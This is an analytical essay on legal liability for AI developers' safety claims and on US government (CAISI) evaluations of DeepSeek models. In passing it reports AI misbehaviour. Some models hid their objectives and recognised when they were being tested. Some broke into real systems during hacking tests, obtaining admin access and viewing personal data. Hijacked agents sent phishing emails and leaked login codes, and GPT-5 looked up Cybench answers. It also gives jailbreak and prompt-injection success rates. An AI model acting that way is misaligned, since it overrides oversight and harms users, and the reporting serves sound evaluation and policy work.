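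These terms are modest, but they would improve many AI safety claims. OpenAI, for example, would probably have to publish the flag counts behind its claim that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned.

### Checkable claims and puffery

Texas could challenge the hallucination rates because they were specific. But a company can call its chatbot delightful without having to prove it, because American law treats vague praise as "puffery", a boast that no reasonable buyer would rely on as fact.

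Context can turn a boast into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery but became misleading next to advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the comparison affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, "our best-aligned model" may be puffery in a speech but become a factual claim when it appears next to a chart of alignment scores.

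The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests prove the claim, it must have tests that prove it.

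In 2025 the FTC applied these rules to Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector worked well only on academic writing, and in independent testing it was right 53% of the time on general text. Workado accepted an order not to make such claims without evidence. The case is a useful precedent for safety evaluations, because a score can be accurate for the conditions of the test and still mislead people who use the product in other conditions. For example, an alignment score can mislead users about how a model behaves outside the test if the model recognised that it was being tested.

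### What developers tell corporate buyers

Frontier developers have mostly kept their sales language too vague to be easily challenged as misleading. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic describes "systematic evaluations at defined intervals" for warning signs and says it studies risks such as hacking and harm to children. A regulator would find it hard to show that this description, or the word "robust" on the Fable 5.2 product page, is false.

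Corporate buyers have good reason to care about only some safety results. If a bank's AI agent obeys instructions planted in an email, the bank bears the loss, so it should want to know how well a model resists such instructions. The bank loses almost nothing if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, an analyst firm's note on the AI market, lists reliability, security and business value as the main issues in corporate adoption, and a dangerous-capability evaluation relates only indirectly to these.

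Anthropic lost goodwill over some of its safety measures. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers had complained about how often the models refused requests. Anthropic had also required the storage of customers' data so that it could monitor for misuse, and it introduced a system that made the storage unnecessary.

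In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz lists the storage rule among several possible reasons for what he considered a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor in Astra. Revenue still grew by about 47% in three months, so customers were hardly leaving in large numbers. But their complaints suggest that weaker safeguards, as well as stronger ones, can help a developer win corporate customers.

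### Anthropic's prospectus

Investors got a much longer account of the risks than customers did. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The announcement was only two short paragraphs because securities rules limit what a company can say at that stage. The statement became public on October 26 as *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic’s prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

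On the cover of its SEC filing, Anthropic presents safety as part of its governance. It describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to "safety and responsibility". The test results matter more in the risk factors, the section where a company lists what could go wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's warning there that its most capable models "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. This warning is close to Anthropic's conclusion in the September system card, but it omits the virology score and expert exercises that supported that conclusion.

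Anthropic was more candid about the difficulty of measuring alignment in the filing than in its launch posts. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A customer who reads in a launch post that a model is well aligned would benefit from knowing this too.

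The company also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. In one case, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But in its own September assessment, it had judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

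The risk factors that ABC News and Axios quoted contain no benchmark scores. Anthropic did give a figure for a product's commercial performance, saying that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). Analysts also use capability scores to value the company. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the public filing, scores Anthropic 9.0 for how well it can defend its market position, partly because Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 58.6% on a coding benchmark. Investors could reasonably want similar figures for safety, but most would not know what a virology score means, and any score would be out of date within months.

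A warning in a prospectus can also be a selling point. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to say it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for research progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The statement appears among the risks, but on Mowshowitz's reading, using AI to improve AI is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who believes that could take the new warning as good news.

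### How candid the filing is

Readers disagree about whether Anthropic said too much or too little about danger. Mills called the filing unusually candid. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Mowshowitz instead thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company.

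A long list of risk factors is poor evidence of candour, because companies add them partly to protect themselves. An investor who received a specific warning will find it harder to claim deception later. Mowshowitz makes a better argument, based on the grammar of the most important passage. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI could threaten humanity. This wording does not commit the company to holding those concerns itself. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

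Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The objection is fair, though it is mainly a criticism of securities law. A shareholder who paid $83 for a share can lose at most $83 on it, however much harm the company does. The share price therefore reflects only a small part of the harm a catastrophe would cause, so the shares' 17% gain by the close of their first day was not a judgment about public safety.

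### What counts as misleading an investor

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

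For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court said in 1988 that importance depends on both how likely the event is and how large it would be:

importance ≈ probability × magnitude.

A 1% chance of an accident that would halve a company's value is comparable, on average, to a certain loss of 0.5%. A developer therefore cannot treat a catastrophic risk as immaterial just because it rates the probability as "low".

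Courts have also allowed suits against companies that described something as a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic's lawyers evidently had this in mind when the company told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Saying only that the safeguards might be circumvented would have been true but misleading, because they already had been.

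Opinions get more protection, but the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case that they can still mislead if the company does not believe them, or if it leaves out facts about their basis that would change how a reasonable investor reads them. For example, "We believe that the risk is low" could be unlawful if a company's staff had evidence that its monitoring often failed and kept that evidence out of the document, even if they sincerely believed the statement. System cards and launch posts usually fall under a different rule, which requires an investor to show that the company knew it was misleading people or was reckless about it.

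An AI developer that advertised a low rate of misbehaviour before a serious accident could expect a lawsuit like the one against the coal company Massey Energy. Massey had told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average, citing its accident rate. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors sued, alleging that the company had misled them about safety. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and it settled for $265 million. The parallel is imperfect because mines count injuries in a fairly standard way, whereas AI developers design their own alignment tests.

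### The 2026 suits and subpoenas

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, misled consumers about the product's safety, and failed to disclose known risks. They say the chatbot has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works.

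OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. It says that no system can be perfect, but that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 who joined litigation against Meta in 2023. But the stakes could be high. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

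The states' case appears to rest more on general assurances and omissions than on any published score. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does harm. OpenAI could answer that no reasonable person takes "safe" to mean that a chatbot never gives bad advice. The states have a stronger argument if they can show that OpenAI knew about a specific danger and did not disclose it, because then they do not have to settle what "safe" means. Internal evaluations could be the best evidence for either side. A test showing that ChatGPT often agreed with deluded users would help the states if OpenAI had done nothing about it, but would help OpenAI if it had fixed the problem before release.

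OpenAI's reply raises the same legal question. "Industry-leading" alone is probably puffery, but a court could check the statement that many other products lack these protections.

Some of the states' demands go well beyond advertising. Fortune headlined its report *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), and Xinhua reports that the demands include limits on developing self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown. If a court ordered these limits, what OpenAI could lawfully build would depend on alignment evaluations. The judge would need a method for demonstrating alignment, and researchers have not agreed on one.

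The FTC's investigation is less advanced. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Receiving a subpoena does not mean a company has been accused of breaking the law. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

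The Pieces settlement and the state suits deal mostly with everyday harms, such as a wrong medical summary or harmful conversations with a vulnerable teenager, while developers' best-known evaluations test for catastrophes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has accused Anthropic of neglecting harm from current technology in favour of distant catastrophes. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf also says that the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it was dropping. Catastrophe testing is still worthwhile, but it would do little to defend a developer against the claims states have brought so far.

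### More accurate claims or fewer numbers

Liability gives a company a reason to be accurate, and also a reason to be vague. Suppose a claim brings in extra sales of B, and there is a chance q that it leads to a legal loss of L. The claim is then worth

B − qL.

Suppose a precise safety score would bring a company $20 million in sales, with a 5% chance of a $200 million legal loss, while the word "robust" would bring $12 million with no legal risk. After the expected loss, the score is worth $10 million, so the company will say "robust". If better testing costs $3 million but cuts the chance of a loss to 1%, the score is worth $15 million, and the company will improve the test and publish the score. These figures are invented, but they show that liability improves claims only if careful testing greatly reduces a company's risk of being sued. That is plausible for a medical product's hallucination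 rate, which someone can check against patients' records, but less so for alignment, where even a careful test may fail to predict what a model does after release.

Legal protection for puffery makes vague claims more attractive. If courts treated vague safety promises as factual more often, so that "robust" carried a 3% chance of the same loss, the word would be worth only $6 million, less than even the original score.

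Testing can also create evidence against the company. A developer that never measures how its chatbot responds to delusions has no damaging results for an attorney general to demand. Companies must have a reasonable basis for their factual claims, which limits the advantage of not testing, but a company can avoid this rule by making no factual claims.

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are some evidence against the fear that liability will stop companies from disclosing risks. It submitted its draft prospectus in June, then published a long risk report in August, in which it conceded that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In September it published its higher estimate of misalignment risk, along with more alignment and hacking results.

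But this evidence covers only one company over less than six months, and the company had already promised to publish much of this material. Investors would also have had grounds to complain if Anthropic had hidden bad results just before selling them shares. Publishing unflattering scores will be harder now that the shares trade, because each one could move the price and lead to a lawsuit.

An article on the website The State of AI makes the best case for liability. It argues that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with almost nothing to lose, and that doing so set the company apart from its competitors. But in a prospectus, the company is liable for what it tells investors. The cautious wording about "concerns" suggests that liability did change what Anthropic said, though the result was more guarded than its chief executive's public statements.

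Legal liability is least effective at deterring the largest harms. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new frontier models, so they could not avoid liability by saying nothing. The law exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should help honest developers whose tests turn out to be wrong. It did not prescribe particular tests, however, so a developer could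 still comply by publishing carefully worded summaries with very few numbers.

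## The first United States evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025

Consumer and securities law restrain companies selling something, but do little to restrain a government that publishes test results about a foreign company's product. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published the first US government evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had spread around the world since January. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers.

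The White House made the request in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July. It asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Alignment here means agreement with a political line, not the safety property that developers test for. The words "as appropriate" left CAISI free to withhold results. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, omits those words and presents publication as part of the instruction.

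CAISI went well beyond talking points, and also evaluated the models' abilities, cost, security and adoption.

### Capability scores

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to DeepSeek's app or its servers in China.

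The first main finding was that the best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI republished eight of the scores that December in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a short NIST report on another Chinese model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
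|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
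| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

"Over 20% more" appears to be a relative figure. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points, or 22% more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best US model solved 82% and 84% more tasks than V3.1, so the headline understates the gap in hacking. But the best US model was GPT-5 on Cybench and Opus 4 on the other two benchmarks. If GPT-5 had been the only US model tested, the software gap would have been 15%.

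CAISI counted V3.1's low hacking scores as poor performance, although they are also good news for anyone worried about criminals using the model.

The software result is the most disputed. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores on knowledge tests were close to those DeepSeek had reported for itself, but that its SWE-bench Verified scores differed widely from DeepSeek's. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI had also noticed such differences and attributed them to factors such as the agent software, token budgets and available tools. A set-up that suits one model better than another can change the size of the gap between their scores, and perhaps which model scores higher.

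NIST marks its press release as updated on November 20, 2025, without saying what changed. The body text, including every figure and the Commerce Secretary's statement, is the same as in a copy that Mireles (2025) posted on October 8 in *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*, so the update did not change the findings. CAISI did not revise the disputed software score either. Ticong gave it as 55% on October 2, and it was still 54.8% in December.

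CAISI has also found a small problem that favoured an American model. According to NIST, CAISI searched its Cybench transcripts for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up an answer online, and none involving DeepSeek's R1 models. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three cases could account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1, and for less if CAISI ran each task several times.

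### The claim that DeepSeek costs more

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 cost more to run than a comparable US model, a surprise because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the US model as GPT-5-mini. CAISI chose it because it performed at about V3.1's level, then compared what each model cost to run on 13 performance benchmarks. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's price per token was low, but retries and extra steps added to the total.

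Comparing the cost of a finished job is sensible, since that is what a buyer cares about. But the comparison covers only one U.S. model, though NIST put it under the heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". The trade publication MeriTalk then reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, when NIST had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less. That makes DeepSeek about 54% more expensive, so MeriTalk understated DeepSeek's extra cost.

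The cost comparison went out of date almost immediately. DeepSeek had just released a newer model, V3.2, which CAISI did not test, and cut its prices by more than half, according to a story on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If the new model used as many tokens as the old one, a cost of 100 would have fallen below 50, less than GPT-5-mini's 65. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

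### Hijacking and jailbreaking

CAISI had been testing whether planted instructions could hijack AI agents since before the Action Plan, and the method was not originally aimed at Chinese developers. NIST explained at the time that the tests used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as a workplace and a bank, and were run on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

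In the September evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on US frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The press release contains the ratio but not the underlying rates, which a business would need to judge the risk, since the same ratio could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%.

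News coverage reported some of the rates, and they are high. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Daily Security Review put V3.1's rate of sending phishing emails when hijacked at 48%, compared with zero for the leading US model. Rates like these are concerning for a company that lets an agent read its email, regardless of how they compare with those of US models.

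However, "US frontier models" meant GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI reported only that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, which could mean that it was much safer than R1-0528 or just as easy to hijack. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines cannot use GPT-5 or Opus 4, so it needs the comparison with gpt-oss, which NIST left out of its headlines.

The American open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted jailbreaking clearly better than DeepSeek's models. CAISI used one well-known jailbreaking technique to make overtly malicious requests, on subjects including harmful biology and hacking. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Only DeepSeek's models helped with most of the requests.

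CAISI used only one technique, so the 8% success rate against the American models is a minimum. The 94% rate against DeepSeek's models leaves a more skilful attacker little room to improve.

It is less clear how much a jailbreak of an open-weight model matters. In a later assessment of another Chinese model, NIST (2026) pointed out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. A capable criminal could do this to gpt-oss as well. DeepSeek's weakness to jailbreaks therefore matters most to companies that build public products on its models, and to the public if unskilled people can get dangerous help with a prompt copied from the internet.

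### Private firms' tests of DeepSeek

Security companies had reached similar conclusions eight months earlier. On January 31, 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful prompts they tried, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%. A result of 50 out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%, which is also CAISI's figure for the updated model, although CAISI used different prompts.

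Cisco's comparison also included Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from Meta, which complied with 96% of the prompts and was barely safer than R1 on this test. The weakness was therefore not unique to Chinese models. Open weights alone do not explain DeepSeek's result, because gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted most of CAISI's requests in September.

Other companies mostly published individual examples. Tech Monitor reported that Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, got R1 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, CalypsoAI got advice on evading the police, and the Israeli firm Kela got malware. A single success shows that a jailbreak is possible but not how often it works. Unit 42's Sam Rubin said his team had broken DeepSeek's safeguards "at a much faster rate" than other models', but the report of his comment includes no figures.

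Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) also reported that, in the same week, the cloud security firm Wiz had found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys open to the internet. This was a serious failure by DeepSeek as a service provider, but it does not affect people who download the weights and run them elsewhere.

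All these companies had products to sell. Cisco had announced one for protecting companies' AI applications that same month, and DeepSeek was the biggest story in technology, so a quick test of R1 was an easy way to get into the news. But a security vendor profits when customers think AI models in general are unsafe, and has much less reason to exaggerate the gap between Chinese and American ones. CAISI had the opposite incentive. The vendors and CAISI still agree on the direction of the gap, which makes the finding more credible than it would be from either source alone.

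Two later pieces of evidence are also consistent with this. Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. They would have had little reason to build it if the original had been robust, and they could build it only because the weights were public. In 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak shared on social media for V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek's next flagship model.

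### Party narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It scored the answers against lists of party talking points. As CAISI described the measure in December, the score is the average share of those points that a model agrees with when asked a question:

score = (1/n) × (a<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>/m<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>/m<sub>n</sub>),

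where n is the number of questions, m<sub>i</sub> is the number of talking points listed for question i, and a<sub>i</sub> is the number that the answer repeats. A model that repeated one of four listed points on every question would score 25%.

NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the US models did. Ticong reports that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the US models scored 2 to 3%. V3.1 was therefore about twice as likely as a US model to repeat a Chinese Communist Party claim in English, and four to six times as likely in Chinese. At least on this measure, an American using V3.1 in English would seldom have encountered such a claim.

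Outside research supports the finding that DeepSeek's models follow the party line more closely. China Media Project (2025), using data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai, called R1-0528 the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then. In December, CAISI ranked it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. R1-0528 was also DeepSeek's best model in the security tests. The think tank CEIAS asked DeepSeek about politics and human rights in countries other than China, and about a quarter of the answers on sensitive topics still contained party messaging.

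Censorship is probably not the only cause. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on a *Nature* study that found that Chinese state media gets into AI models' training data and can influence their answers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Some of DeepSeek's score may come from the Chinese text in its training data, and the rest from deliberate control. CAISI's test cannot separate the two, though users get the same answers either way.

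### "American AI dominates"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said in the press release that the evaluation clearly showed "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

An American model led on all eight benchmarks in the table, so the evaluation supports the claim of dominance if "American AI" means the best American model on each test. The claim fails for American models in general, because V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the benchmarks and Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's best models, on three. The American models CAISI tested came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none came from Google, Meta or xAI. MeriTalk noted the absence of xAI's Grok, which is known for producing misinformation and hateful language.

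The description "trailing far behind" is fair for hacking, where the gaps were 30 points or more, but wrong for general knowledge, where V3.1 came within about a point of the leader on MMLU-Pro. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that the United States led China by roughly eight months.

Lutnick's warning about foreign AI goes well beyond what CAISI measured. The security results give a company good reason not to let DeepSeek manage its email, but they cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous, because CAISI tested only one foreign company. A French or Korean model might do better than gpt-oss. CAISI itself said more mildly that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

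Lutnick also posted the results on X, thanking President Trump for the Action Plan. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* went further than CAISI, stating that OpenAI and Anthropic beat Chinese models across 19 benchmarks. CAISI had claimed a lead on "almost every" benchmark, and only 13 of the 19 measured performance. Critics of China in American politics soon took up the security and censorship findings too.

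### Eric Hartford's objections

Eric Hartford published the fullest criticism, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, in which he called the evaluation a "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. Hartford makes uncensored AI models, including Dolphin, so he has a professional interest in models that rarely refuse. But most of the essay's objections are factual claims that readers can check.

Hartford is wrong to say that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI tested gpt-oss on the capability benchmarks and in both kinds of security test. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but offers no test results to counter CAISI's. Hartford could fairly have complained that CAISI used only one American open-weight model, and that it was a recent one from a company with a large safety staff. Cisco's result for Llama suggests that the jailbreaking gap could have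 been much smaller with a different American model.

The objection that CAISI never tested American models for American bias is correct. CAISI asked the American models the same questions about China, but it had no list of US government talking points to score any model against. An American model was very unlikely to do worse than a Chinese one on such a test, so the result is weak evidence of which country's models are more politically neutral. The White House did worry about a different kind of bias in American models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government on the day the Action Plan came out.

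Hartford calls CAISI's private benchmarks "advocacy research" because nobody else can reproduce them. Keeping test questions private has a good purpose, since models cannot then have trained on the answers. The main capability findings also do not depend on the private benchmarks. The benchmarks in the table are public and show the same wide gap in hacking. The objection is stronger where CAISI's own choices shape the result, as with its lists of party narratives, because an outsider who wants to dispute a score needs to see how CAISI worded each talking point.

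Hartford writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that CAISI gave no method. CAISI's claim was about the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which can be higher even when each token is cheaper. It also explained how it had matched the models.

Hartford's most important argument is that where a user's data goes depends on where the model runs. Prompts typed into DeepSeek's app go to servers in China, but when people run the weights on their own computers, nothing leaves those machines. Hartford invites readers to confirm this by watching their network traffic. CAISI produced no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in the weights and did not allege any in its press release. Hartford is right that readers who see "adversary AI" and "national security" in the same announcement could easily imagine them.

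But the network test would not detect the danger that CAISI measured. A language model can't send data by itself, but an agent built on it can send email and run programs. If the agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page, it may send a password to a criminal who has no connection with China. CAISI found this weakness in locally run weights, so keeping the model off Chinese servers does not remove it.

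Hartford also recommends filters around any model, whatever its country of origin. CAISI's comparison may have been somewhat unfair to DeepSeek in this respect. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public, so CAISI presumably tested them through their developers' services, which can include extra protections, whereas it tested DeepSeek's weights without DeepSeek's service. A careful company would add its own filters before using either DeepSeek or gpt-oss, and CAISI's figures do not show how much difference those filters would make.

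Hartford's last complaint is that CAISI treated DeepSeek's popularity as a threat. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, under a subheading that listed adoption among the things on which DeepSeek lagged. Adoption could grow that fast and still lag if it started from a low base. DeepSeek did lead in queries through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than gpt-oss in its first month. But based on the comparisons CAISI published in December, people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often in its first month as they had R1.

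Counting users is reasonable if the models have a security flaw, because wider use gives attackers more agents to hijack. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since a single download may serve a million customers or none. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, urged policymakers to start from a detailed understanding of how people deploy them. For DeepSeek, that would mean finding out how many downloads ended up in agents with access to email, passwords or money.

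## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the claim of an eight-month lag

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, its open-weight flagship, on April 24, 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A week later, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI had compared models one benchmark at a time. A single lag in months is much easier to repeat in a speech or a headline, but it depends on several choices about how to calculate it.

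The published V4 evaluation covers only ability and cost. It has no results on hijacking, jailbreaking or Chinese Communist Party narratives. Hacking is the only dangerous capability it tests, and a high hacking score raises a model's overall rating.

### From scores to ability

CAISI adapted a method from educational testing, item response theory, which uses exam results to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. In the version CAISI chose, each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

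p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and reported V4's scores on nine of those benchmarks.

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e<sup>θ − δ</sup>, so when one model's odds are divided by another's, the difficulty cancels out. The ratio is therefore the same on every task. CAISI put ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds, which makes the ratio between models with scores s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>

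3<sup>(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>)/200</sup>.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 3<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 12, times V4's. The resulting difference in success rates is small on easy tasks and very large on hard ones. If V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time. If V4 solves it half the time, GPT-5.5 should reach about 93%, and if V4 solves it only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 58%.

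The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, which implies about three times V4's odds of success on every task. But V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two in science. V4's overall score averages mathematics at least as good as Opus 4.6's with much worse hacking. CAISI says it chose the one-number version because it is simple and predicts results well. Those are good reasons to use one number for ranking models, but a company choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from the separate scores.

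### From ability to months

To get a lag, CAISI plotted the best publicly released models from each country by score and release date, and fitted a straight line to each group. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how far back one has to go to find American models at the current Chinese level. If the American line is g points higher and rises by b points a month,

lag = g / b.

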